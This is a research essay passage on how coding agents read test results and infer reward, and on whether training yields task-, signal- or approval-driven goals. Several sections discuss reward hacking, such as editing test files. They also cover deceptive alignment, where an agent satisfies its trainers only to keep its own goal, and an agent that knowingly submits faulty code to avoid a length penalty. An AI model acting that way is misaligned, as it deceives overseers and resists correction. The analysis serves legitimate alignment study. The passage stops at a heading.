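A language-model agent with a secure hidden grader is in a different position from all of them. Its training reward comes from the private tests, so editing a public test to make it pass earns no reward directly and destroys evidence the agent could have used. If the grader depends on something the agent can edit, such as a test file in the project, the agent is in the same situation as the first agent. Tampering can then raise the reward itself, which is a form of reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

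Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made of things the agent must handle to do its job. Coding tasks are often like this, since the tests sit in the same project as the code under repair. The platform measures corruption as the gap between the value written to a register and the value read from it, but its designers admit they have no principled way to tell active tampering from accidental damage. The same difficulty arises when an agent deletes a test file, since it might have done so to hide a failure or because it mistook the file for one of its own temporary scripts.

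### When nobody explains the feedback

Using Bayes' rule to infer reward from feedback requires already knowing how the two are linked, $P(o\mid R,h)$. Theorists have studied what a learner can do without reliable access to the reward, and their frameworks differ in where knowledge of that link comes from. In each framework, a single learner chooses the actions and improves from the results. In language-model training, however, only the optimiser has access to the reward, so a proof that learning is impossible without reward applies to the policy during an episode or after deployment, but not to the training process.

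The hardest case is feedback with no agreed meaning. A prosthetic arm might receive brain signals from its wearer with no labels showing which of them express satisfaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in single rounds. The learner sees a context $x$ and picks one of $K$ actions. The environment then generates a hidden reward of 0 or 1 and a feedback signal $y$ that the learner sees. The learner must find both a good policy $\pi$ and a *decoder* $\psi$, a function that turns each signal into a guess, between 0 and 1, at the reward.

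Maximising the decoded reward fails, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal gets a perfect result with any policy. The learner instead maximises the improvement over a policy $\pi_0$ that acts at random. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's true average reward and $V(\pi,\psi)$ its average decoded reward, then

$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_0,\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0]\big)$$

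The first factor on the right is how much better than random the policy really is. The second is how well the decoder separates success from failure. The always-1 decoder now scores zero because its second factor is zero. The equation requires *conditional independence*, meaning that the signal depends on the context and the action only through the reward. Otherwise the decoder could be more accurate for some policies than for others, which would make comparing them unfair.

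Two negative factors also have a positive product, so a policy that always fails, paired with a decoder that reads every signal backwards, looks like an improvement. With ten actions, of which one is right, random choice succeeds a tenth of the time. The best policy with the correct decoder scores $1-0.1=0.9$, and the worst policy with the reversed decoder scores $(0-0.1)\times(-1)=0.1$, so the learner picks the right pair. With two actions, both pairs score 0.5 and the learner cannot tell them apart. The theory therefore also assumes that random choice does badly enough. Under both assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that a learner with enough data can come close to the best policy available to it.

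They tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit an image showed, then received a second image, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The learner was not told that a 1 was good. From 60,000 random guesses, it learned to classify 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that was given the actual reward for each guess and 90.6% for one trained on the correct labels.

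Sorting the feedback images into groups would also have solved that task, but it does not work in general. Xie and colleagues construct a version where a right guess produces, say, a 7 and a wrong guess produces any other digit at random. Under random guessing, all ten digits then appear equally often, so the learner cannot tell from the feedback alone that 7 marks a right guess. It can find out only by noticing that some way of guessing produces 7s far more often than chance.

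Conditional independence fails badly for coding agents, because an error message quotes the agent's own code and so depends on the action as well as the result. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption to let the signal depend on the action but still not on the context. The relaxed assumption also fails, because the same program with the same verdict would produce a different report on a task with different tests. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original assumption and enforces it by choosing a decoder that limits how much the signal reveals about the context and action beyond the reward. For an error message, this would discard the details that depend on the code, which the agent needs to make the repair.

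Language models rarely have to learn from scratch which feedback indicates success. Their training text contains many examples in which "passed" is good news, and the optimiser has access to real rewards, which can correct a wrong association during training. An ambiguous user reply is more like the brain signals, since "ok" may mean approval from one person and resignation from another.

### When finding out costs something

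*Partial monitoring* starts from the opposite assumption, that the learner knows in advance what every piece of feedback means. The learner plays many rounds of a game against an opponent who has secretly fixed an outcome for each round. It holds two tables. One gives its loss (a reward with the sign reversed) for every combination of action and outcome, and the other gives the symbol it will see. It never sees the loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a spam filter:

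| Filter's answer | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Symbol if spam | Symbol if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | 1 | 2 |

The first two answers always produce the same symbol, so the filter learns nothing from them. "Don't know" carries a penalty of $c$ and reveals the correct answer, as if a person had checked the message.

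The theory measures performance by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the single action that would have done best over all the rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a proof that every finite game falls into one of four classes, according to how the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds $n$. This regret is zero in *trivial* games, grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ in *easy* games and as $n^{2/3}$ in *hard* games, and grows in proportion to $n$ in *hopeless* games. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would mean a regret of about 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and a million in a hopeless one.

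The spam game's class depends on $c$, the loss from checking. If $c$ is zero, the filter can always check and the game is trivial. The game is easy for larger $c$ up to 0.5. Above 0.5 it is hard, because checking then loses more than a coin toss would on average, so the filter would check only to learn. Without checking as a third answer, the game is hopeless. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the general distinction between easy and hard games as whether getting information adds a small loss or a heavy one.

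Hopelessness has an exact test. Let $\ell_{ai}$ be the loss of action $a$ under outcome $i$, and $\Phi_{ki}$ the symbol that action $k$ produces under that outcome. The learner can compare actions $a$ and $b$ if there are weights $v$ such that

$$\sum_k v(k,\Phi_{ki})=\ell_{ai}-\ell_{bi}\quad\text{for every outcome } i$$

In the spam game, weighting symbol 1 by −1 and symbol 2 by +1 after "don't know", and everything else by 0, gives the difference in loss between "spam" and "not spam". The learner can choose an action from such differences without recovering the losses themselves. A game is *globally observable* when such weights exist for every pair of actions that matters. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) still assumes global observability and excludes hopeless games.

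A coding agent that runs a test suite before submitting is similar to the filter that answers "don't know". The run takes a turn and, under a length penalty like that of Golubev and colleagues, can reduce reward, so it is worthwhile only when the result might change what the agent does next. However, the regret rates do not carry over to the agent. It has no table of losses and symbols, does not know which private tests exist, chooses among far more programs than anyone could list, and normally submits once per task instead of playing the same game many times.

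The test for hopelessness is more useful. Two repairs to the DeepChem bug might both correctly report nine rows after the user removes a row from a ten-row dataset, but behave differently on an empty dataset, which no visible test covers. Rerunning the visible tests cannot show which repair the hidden test would accept. The agent must either write a new test or go back to the bug report, and a new test helps only if the agent has some way to know the right answer.

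### When the reward goes missing

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced *monitored Markov decision processes*, which model multi-step tasks where the agent sees its reward only some of the time. Their example is a household robot whose owner supplies the reward. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. At each step, a separate process called the *monitor* determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank, written $\bot$. The agent aims to maximise the total reward, including the part it never sees, minus any penalty for monitoring.

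Treating an unseen reward as zero leads to bad behaviour. In one small example, moving from B to A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives +2, while the two moves of a round trip between B and C give −1 and +1. The agent can choose to see its reward on any move without penalty. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero chooses to see its reward only on the way back from A. It therefore calculates a total of +2 for each round trip to A, when the true total is −8.

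Parisi and colleagues found the same fault in a nine-cell grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, some cells carried a penalty of 10, and each request for monitoring subtracted 0.2. The agent that treated missing rewards as zeros walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and requested monitoring as it reached the goal. Another agent left steps with missing rewards out of its updates, and it learned to request monitoring all the time. When a button in the grid controlled the monitoring, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had learned nothing about that situation. The agent that succeeded in every version recorded the average reward it had observed for each action in each cell, and used that average whenever the real reward was missing.

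They prove that this method finds the best policy under three conditions, given enough exploration in a finite environment. The agent must be able to reach every situation from every other, every reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or a blank. Even then, the agent may have to give up some reward to learn. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that must press a button to see its rewards and is penalized for doing so, although the best policy never presses it.

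If some rewards can never be seen, the agent may be unable to identify the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a path that leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, where the agent can never see which. It recommends assuming the worst, which protects the agent from the snake but may mean missing the treasure. If the monitor never shows any reward, the problem is hopeless in a sense close to that used in partial monitoring. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, define a hopeless problem as one in which, as far as the agent can tell, any policy could be the best.

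Taken literally, that describes the usual language-model agent, whose own reward is blank at every step. Two things help the agent. Its weights already reflect rewards used to train it on earlier tasks, and it reads test results and error messages, which this framework does not include. A passed public test is neither the true reward nor a blank, so the truthfulness condition does not cover it. An agent that treated the pass as the reward would be making a mistake that the proof assumes cannot happen.

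For a trained policy, the nearest counterpart to the successful agent's table is what the policy has learned about which work scores well. That knowledge must apply to tasks the policy has never seen, and a table of separate cells cannot generalize in this way. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table with a neural network and tested it on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for each dry plant it waters and loses 1 for each wet one. The network could estimate rewards in unmonitored places from similar monitored ones, and the robot came close to the best policy in some environments that are unsolvable according to the theory for tables.

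The same ability can extend a reward estimate to places where it is wrong, which they call *overgeneralisation*. To counter this, they train several reward networks and choose actions according to the average of the most pessimistic ones, so the robot becomes cautious where the networks disagree. This gives little protection when all the networks make the same mistake. A coding agent would face that problem if the public tests closely matched the private ones in every training task, because its training would give it no reason to doubt a pass.

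## What an agent that tracks success might be tracking

A coding agent that reruns its script until the output is right estimates how well its attempt is going and acts on that estimate. This is *success tracking*, and any competent agent needs it when a task takes several steps and can go wrong partway. It reveals little about the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can check for the same result, just as a locksmith and a burglar both check whether the lock has opened.

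*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) makes the tracking explicit by prompting the model to read the record of an attempt and label the latest step positive, neutral or negative, with a short reason. A step is positive if it clearly brings the agent closer to completing the task or gathers information that later helps, and negative if it wastes effort, undoes progress or leaves the agent stuck. The labels refer to the task rather than a score, but an agent that cared only about its score would have good reason to produce the same labels.

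### Three goals behind the same behaviour

At least three goals could explain why a coding agent tracks its success:

- **The task as stated.** The agent aims for what the instructions describe. In the DeepChem example, this is a dataset that reports its true size after a user removes a row.
- **The visible signal.** The agent aims for favourable feedback, such as a report that all tests passed or a reply from a pleased user.
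- **The grader's approval.** The agent aims for a high score from the grader, whatever the grader checks. This is also called *reward-seeking*.

We call agents with these goals task-driven, signal-driven and approval-driven. Having a goal here means only that an agent's choices tend to favour certain outcomes across many situations. It implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings.

Let $T$ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, let $V$ be 1 if the visible feedback is favourable, and let $G$ be 1 if the grader approves. Each agent chooses the action with the best prospects by its own measure:

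$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid h_t,a],\qquad X=T,\;V\text{ or }G$$

If the three measures agree whatever the agent does, the three expectations are equal, so the three agents make the same choices. When the DeepChem script prints ten instead of nine, all three look for the bug. When Python reports a misspelt name, all three correct it. Since they earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which goal emerges from training. That depends on other things, such as the initial weights.

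*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates the problem with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp, which only the button can light, so an agent that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamplight. An observer could work out from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but the optimiser evaluates agents by their behaviour, so the delay does not help it tell the two apart.

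These goals lead to different behavior when the measures of success give different results. Suppose the agent's repair passes every visible test but fails on an empty dataset, and the agent notices. A signal-driven agent submits the repair because the visible tests pass, while a task-driven agent fixes the fault. An approval-driven agent has to weigh the fix against the length penalty. If the extra turns add 0.05 to the penalty and the agent estimates a 10% chance that the hidden test covers empty datasets, it makes the fix, which gains 0.10 on average. If it estimates a 2% chance, the average gain is only 0.02, so it submits the program despite knowing about the fault.

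### Whether an agent can pursue a reward it never sees

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik distinguishes what a system is *optimised for* from what it is *optimising for*. Evolution optimised people for replication, but people do not usually aim at it. If they did, far more of them would donate eggs and sperm. A bottle cap is highly optimised for its purpose but does not optimise for anything itself.

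His example from machine learning is an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, which is always a red door. After training, with its weights frozen, the agent enters mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might still find the exit, fail altogether, or navigate skilfully to the red objects. In the last case, its goal seems to have been red things all along, even though it was rewarded for reaching exits.

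Mikulik's explanation of the gap goes too far, because an agent can pursue a reward it never observes. The explanation is that only the optimiser uses the reward, which is true of most language-model agents, and that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". But a student can work all term for an exam mark that arrives after the last lesson, guided by past papers and comments on homework. Similarly, $\mathbb{E}[G\mid h_t,a]$ depends only on the history and the action, so a policy can choose actions by its estimate of the reward without reading the reward. Test results improve the estimate, and even without them the agent could guess from the instructions what a grader would check.

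This shows that an approval-driven policy is possible, but not that training produces one. It also doesn't refute a weaker claim in the same essay, that a policy can at best pursue its own representation of the reward, which may be wrong. When the grader is hidden, the agent's representation is a guess about tests it has never seen.

One reader of the essay wondered what would happen if the agent did see its reward. The reader compared the reward to a small light in the corner of a person's vision that comes on whenever the person does something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants. People with such a light would probably judge better which plans served reproduction, but they might also develop motives aimed at the light or at whatever made it come on. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it was hard for evolution to make them desire it directly, but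 they could have come to desire the light. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees its reward would be more likely to tamper with whatever produces it.

Another reader objected that the light would often come on too late, after the agent's last action. Joining several episodes would solve this, as it does for the bandit networks.

A coding agent's test results are a rough version of the light. They arrive in time for the agent to use them, but they do not always match the score. If training with an indicator tends to produce goals aimed at the indicator, test results should make signal-driven agents more likely. They would make approval-driven agents more likely only if the policy also learned that a separate grader assigns the score. This argument is only an analogy with the light, and nobody has established how strong either effect is.

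### Whether reward becomes the goal or only shapes it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further than Mikulik, arguing that reward is not best understood as expressing a goal at all. The essay concerns policy-gradient training, in which a high reward makes an action more likely by strengthening the computations that produced it. Those computations need not have involved reward.

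Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its responses to them. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone. None of its earlier decisions depended on getting reward, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

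Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. For a coding agent, the corresponding choice would be between a wrong program that the grader accepts and a correct one that it rejects.

Turner disputes the common argument that, because training selects for agents that get high reward, the resulting agents will aim for reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing people who aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and red-seekers equally.

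This reply is sound if the signals that accompany reward do so reliably, but it is weaker for visible feedback that only predicts the score. In the last section's worked example, passing the test suite raised the chance of success only to 0.73. A signal-driven agent would submit after every pass and fail more than a quarter of the time, while task-driven and approval-driven agents would both have reason to keep checking. Training on such a suite therefore discourages agents from pursuing the signal as a goal, but it does not separate pursuing the task from pursuing the grader's approval unless the private tests themselves depart from the task.

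Turner's account also depends on what the policy computes before training. He thinks the most direct way to get a reward optimiser is to start with an agent that already makes some decisions because of reward. A small network with random weights does not do this, but a pretrained language model was trained on a great deal of text about exams and graders, and the system prompt used by Golubev and colleagues includes the information that a system will evaluate its work. If the model writes that the hidden tests probably check empty inputs, acts on that and succeeds, the update makes the same reasoning more likely. Turner says that he had not tried to analyse pretrained models.

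He allows a further exception for agents that train on many kinds of task. Skill at mazes earns reward only in mazes, but reasoning about reward could help with writing sonnets too, so training might strengthen it across all tasks. However, a language-model agent can also read and follow instructions in every task, so variety in the tasks does not by itself favour reasoning about reward over following instructions.

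In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano makes the main argument for approval-driven agents. He reasons that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Training should then select the reward-seeking policy over time.

Steve Byrnes argues that training can reinforce only behavior that the agent tries. If reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the agent may learn to pursue completion, and a sufficiently capable agent might then avoid situations that would change that goal. Christiano considers this plausible only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

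Lukas Finnveden distinguishes two ways in which the reward can differ from the task. It might differ only in a rare situation, such as when the agent has seized control of its own reward, and an agent can avoid ever entering that situation. But when people rate answers, an agent can get slightly more reward in nearly every episode by working out which answer the rater will like most. Byrnes agrees that this small advantage matters if all else is equal, but expects that other pressures could outweigh it, such as *regularisation*, a technique that penalises some settings of the weights.

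Coding agents often encounter small differences of this kind. A length penalty rewards early submission, and a hidden test may reject a correct program for not producing one particular error message. An agent that could predict these quirks would gain a little on many tasks, which supports Christiano's argument, but visible feedback may not contain enough information to predict them.

One experiment suggests that aiming for reward does not always help. *GRACE-DS* (2026) told some agents working on data-science tasks to maximise a *process reward*, a score for their intermediate steps, and measured the quality of their final work on hidden tests, with 480 runs for each version of the instruction. Without the scoring criteria, the instruction raised the process reward by only 0.003 and lowered hidden-test quality by 0.050. When the prompt disclosed the criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and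 quality fell by 0.039. This is weak evidence against Christiano, because he was describing what long training selects and these agents received their goal from a prompt. It does show that aiming for reward does little for an agent that has no good way of acting on that aim.

Training can still fit a policy closely to its reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to choose which information to gather. They behaved most like a planner that considers all the remaining steps when the reward depended on the final outcome, and most like a greedy rule that values only the next observation when it depended on the immediate progress from each step. Giving each action more credit for later progress moved their behaviour from the greedy rule towards full planning. Christiano and Turner would both expect this, since Turner never denied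 that reward shapes behaviour.

### A policy that learns to estimate its reward

One reply to Turner is that a training algorithm without a goal can still produce a policy that has one, just as evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. The policy gradient has no aim and no model of the environment, but the network it trains may acquire its own learning procedure, which estimates reward from experience and chooses actions to increase it. The frozen network that changes arms after a run of losses is an example.

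Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network of this type on a choice task designed for monkeys. They then froze its weights and found units that encoded its last action, its last reward, the interaction of the two and the current value of its choices. In another task, about 37% of the units tracked how changeable the payout probabilities were. The network's own learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to update its weights during training. The network had thus become a learner itself, and it learned differently from the algorithm that trained it.

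Wang and colleagues gave these networks their reward as an input and also trained them to estimate future reward. A language-model policy usually doesn't receive its reward as an input, and it usually isn't trained to estimate future reward. In PPO, for example, a separate function makes that estimate. The experiments show that a network can learn to estimate and increase its reward, but they give little indication of how often a language model does so when test results are its only evidence of reward.

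Behaviour that follows reward closely can also come from a much simpler mechanism. In the bandit whose arms swap, a rule that changes arms after four losses would do about as well as a network that calculates probabilities. If a lamp hung above the better arm, a network that had learned to follow the lamp would change arms as soon as it moved, without a single loss. The network would seem to pursue reward perfectly until someone put the lamp above the wrong arm. Test results play the same role for a coding agent as the lamp does for this network, so an agent that reacts quickly and sensibly to them could have any of the three goals.

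*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives a reason to expect agents to pursue a correlate of reward. Training can build a useful correlate into the policy as a goal, so the policy doesn't have to work out the connection to reward each time it acts. If children cared only about spreading their genes, they would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain.

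Tracking a correlate of the reward works as a shortcut only if the link between the two is fairly stable, though an imperfect link may be enough if the shortcut saves enough computation. A coding agent may save little, because a pretrained model can reason about private tests in a few sentences. The shortcut would be most attractive when the public tests almost always agree with the private ones, which is also when the reward corrects it least.

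### Changing the displayed reward

Alignment researchers have discussed an experiment on these questions since 2019, under the name *reward side-channels*. The experimenter trains an agent that has a memory and sees, at each step, its reward from the previous step. At test time, the experimenter changes the displayed reward and measures the agent's performance on both the original reward and the new one. The experiment compares this agent with two others, one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance what reward each available action would bring.

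Suppose the agent earned reward for collecting apples in training, and the altered display rewards pears. The proposal interprets the result using a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent has *internalised* an objective if training has adjusted its weights until its own goal matches that objective. It *models* the objective if it learns about it from its inputs. An agent that had purely internalised its objective would keep collecting apples, or get confused by the strange display and do badly at both, while an agent that relied purely on modelling would switch to pears.

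No one appears to have published this full comparison. The experiments with frozen bandit networks come close, since the networks adapt to new payouts, but the displayed and real rewards changed together. Monea and colleagues gave language models false feedback, but they didn't train the models on it, and they told the models in the prompt to aim for positive feedback.

A switch to pears would still have two possible explanations: the agent may have the display as its goal, or it may just believe what the display shows. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that is given its full reward function and treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent considers which objectives would have led a designer who had only the training situations in mind to write that function. The function is poor evidence of what the designer wants on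 types of terrain the designer never considered, so the agent plans cautiously there. A task-driven coding agent could treat a test suite in the same way. A test written for a ten-row dataset is weak evidence of what the user wants from an empty one.

Belief can be strong enough to make a task-driven agent look signal-driven. Suppose that the test report was right on all of about a thousand occasions in training, so the agent puts its error rate at one in a thousand. After reviewing its program, the agent is 95% sure that it is correct. An experimenter then falsifies the report so that it shows a failure. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the program is correct become

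$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.001}{0.999}\approx0.019$$

After a false report of failure, the agent should put the probability that its program works at about 2%, so even an agent that cares only about the task should start rewriting a working program. If the experimenter also convinces the agent that the report is now random, the agent learns nothing from it and its estimate stays at 95%. A task-driven agent should then submit its program, while a signal-driven agent would keep trying to get a pass. A useful experiment therefore has to both falsify the feedback and give the agent reason to doubt it.

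### What each goal predicts

Some cases are hard to tell apart even with good experiments. An agent might satisfy the grader as a means to some other goal, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls *deceptive alignment*. In its example, a robot moves on a grid for five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change that goal after the first or second episode, but not later. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

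An agent might serve the grader only as a means to another goal. Such an agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. It would look approval-driven for as long as it believed that training continued. Experiments that change an agent's beliefs about the grader can detect that it is serving the grader, but they cannot by themselves show whether it does so as a means or as a final goal.

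The predictions below assume a competent agent with one dominant goal and clear instructions. If the instructions are vague, even a task-driven agent might take information about the grader as a hint about what the user meant. Real agents may have several goals, or different goals in different situations.

| What the experimenter changes | Task-driven agent | Signal-driven agent | Approval-driven agent |
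|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies the feedback without the agent's knowledge | Acts on the false result as far as it trusts it | Acts on the false result | Acts on the false result as far as it trusts it to predict the score |
| Falsifies the feedback and gives the agent good reason to doubt it | Discounts the result and relies on other checks | Keeps trying to obtain a favourable result | Discounts the result, unless it thinks the grader relies on it too |
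| Removes the feedback | Keeps working and finds other ways to check the task | Loses its target, so it may stop early or look for a substitute signal | Keeps working towards its best guess of what the grader checks |
| Sets the feedback against the instructions, for example with a test that demands a wrong answer | Follows the instructions and leaves the test failing | Makes the test pass | Does whichever it expects the grader to score higher |
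| Changes only the agent's beliefs about the grader | Does the same work as before | Does the same work as before | Changes its work to suit the grader it now expects |

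## Whether training teaches agents to use feedback

A coding agent can earn more reward after training because it writes better programs at the first attempt, even if it hasn't learned anything about reading test results. An experiment on feedback has to separate these two kinds of improvement. *RLEF*, by Gehring and colleagues, does this better than most by comparing training with and without feedback, and then giving the trained models the wrong feedback.

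### Training with test results

The team used Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained the models on about 13,200 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, and evaluated them on 165 others. As described earlier, the models had up to three attempts at each problem, and the reward depended on both the public and private tests. Feedback was limited because at least half of the evaluation problems had only one public test.

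With feedback, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% after. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 10.5% to 16.0%. For comparison, the table's "without feedback" column shows results when the model writes three independent answers to each problem. The single-turn rows show models trained on the same problems with one attempt each and no feedback.

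| Model | Training | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | None | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70 billion | Single-turn | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70 billion | With feedback | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| 8 billion | None | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion | Single-turn | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8 billion | With feedback | 9.5% | 16.0% |

Before training, the feedback barely helped. The smaller model and OpenAI's GPT-4o both did slightly worse with it, and the untrained Llama models often resubmitted the same program after being told it had failed. These models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models use feedback before this training.

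The larger model gained 12.6 points with feedback. Single-turn training also produced 5.4 of those points, so they may reflect programming practice alone. The other 7.2 appeared only when the model trained with feedback. For the smaller model, single-turn training contributed almost nothing.

Imitation did not produce the same skill. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful conversations from the untrained 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned both models on the final, correct answers. The larger model then solved 27.2% of the test problems, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning.

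The comparison with single-turn training leaves two explanations possible. The policy may have learned to read the reports, or it may have learned to make its second attempt different from the first. The trained models did make larger changes between attempts, and such changes would help even a policy that ignored the reports.

### Feedback from an unrelated problem

To tell these explanations apart, Gehring and colleagues gave trained models feedback from a different problem. When a model's program failed, their system picked another problem, ran an incorrect program for that problem on its public tests, and showed the model the result. The models repaired far fewer of their mistakes than they did with the real feedback, whereas a policy that was only varying its attempts should have done as well as before.

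Gehring and colleagues measured the effect using *pass@1*, the chance that a single conversation ends in a correct program, and *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten does. With the unrelated reports, pass@1 fell, and it fell further when the models had more attempts per conversation, while pass@10 fell only slightly. The team concludes that without useful reports the models fall back on producing a series of different, plausible programs, one of which is often right.

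Part of that contrast is arithmetic. If each conversation solves a problem 40% of the time, at least one of ten independent conversations solves it with probability $1-0.6^{10}\approx0.99$. If the rate for a single conversation drops to 30%, that probability is still 0.97. Pass@10 can therefore fall only slightly even when models lose much of their skill at repair, so the fall in pass@1 is better evidence that the models were using the reports.

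Even an irrelevant report still meant that the last program had failed, because the conversation ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests. The swap therefore shows that the policy uses the details of a report, such as the failing case or the expected output. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because an irrelevant report may mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. A report containing only the word "failed" would have separated these two effects. The team made the swap only with trained models, so the evidence that training produced this sensitivity comes from the earlier comparisons.

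More informative reports didn't help consistently. When feedback came from the private tests as well as the public ones, the larger model's score rose from 38.0% to 40.9%, but the smaller model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on the same test set. Even the larger model's gain is doubtful, since it scored 40.1% with public feedback alone in the main results.

The skill carried over unevenly to two easier sets of problems with differently formatted reports. On HumanEval+, feedback raised the larger model's score by 1.8 points both before and after training. On MBPP+, the gain from feedback grew from 3.3 points to 4.6. The smaller model benefited more from training. Feedback lowered its HumanEval+ score by 1.4 points before training but raised it by 2.0 afterward, and its gain from feedback on MBPP+ grew from 2.2 points to 6.1.

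These results don't show that the policy's goal is to pass the tests. Task-driven, signal-driven and approval-driven agents would all repair fewer mistakes after reading a report on the wrong program. They could act differently after passing the public tests, but here the episode ends at that point.

### Learning across whole attempts

*RLEF* trains a policy to revise one program. Three later projects trained language models over several complete attempts at the same task, much as Duan and colleagues did with small networks in mazes. Those networks received their reward as a number, whereas the language models mostly received text. How much each experiment shows about the use of success signals therefore depends on what the text contains.

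*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts from the same starting position, and the trial stops when one succeeds. After a failure, the agent reads a record of what it did, followed by the fixed sentence "The task is NOT successfully completed", and writes a reflection with a new plan. The next attempt begins with the reflection and the record in the prompt. The agent never sees a score, but the training reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the fixed sentence tells the agent as much as the reward would. The agent could also work out that it had failed without the sentence, since a second attempt happens only if the first one failed.

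*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ORBIT, a method with no separate reflection step. The agent keeps the full transcript of its earlier attempts, including game messages such as congratulations for reaching the goal. The paper formally defines this history to include the reward at each step, but its prompts and sample transcript contain only words. The agent makes all three attempts even if it succeeds in the first or second, so it can read about its successes as well as its failures.

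*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returned to written reflections and added games against opponents whose strategy the agent has to infer. The agent reads its past reflections and records of its past attempts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the request for a reflection includes the same fixed sentence about failure as in LaMer.

The methods also differ in what they reward. Let $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ be the rewards of the three attempts.

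| | LaMer | ORBIT | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads between attempts | The record of its failed attempt, a sentence saying that it failed, and its own reflection | The full transcript, including any message of success | Its past reflections and records, with a statement of failure in at least one game |
| Numerical score in the prompts | No | No | No |
| What the optimiser maximises | $R_1+0.6R_2+0.36R_3$ | $R_1+R_2+R_3$ | Roughly $R_3$ |

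MAGE rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before, and these improvements add up to the reward of the last attempt:

$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

An agent trained this way loses nothing by failing early if the failures teach it how to succeed at the end. In practice, Yang and colleagues discount later attempts, so the terms cancel only partly and early success still has some value.

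### What the repeated attempts show

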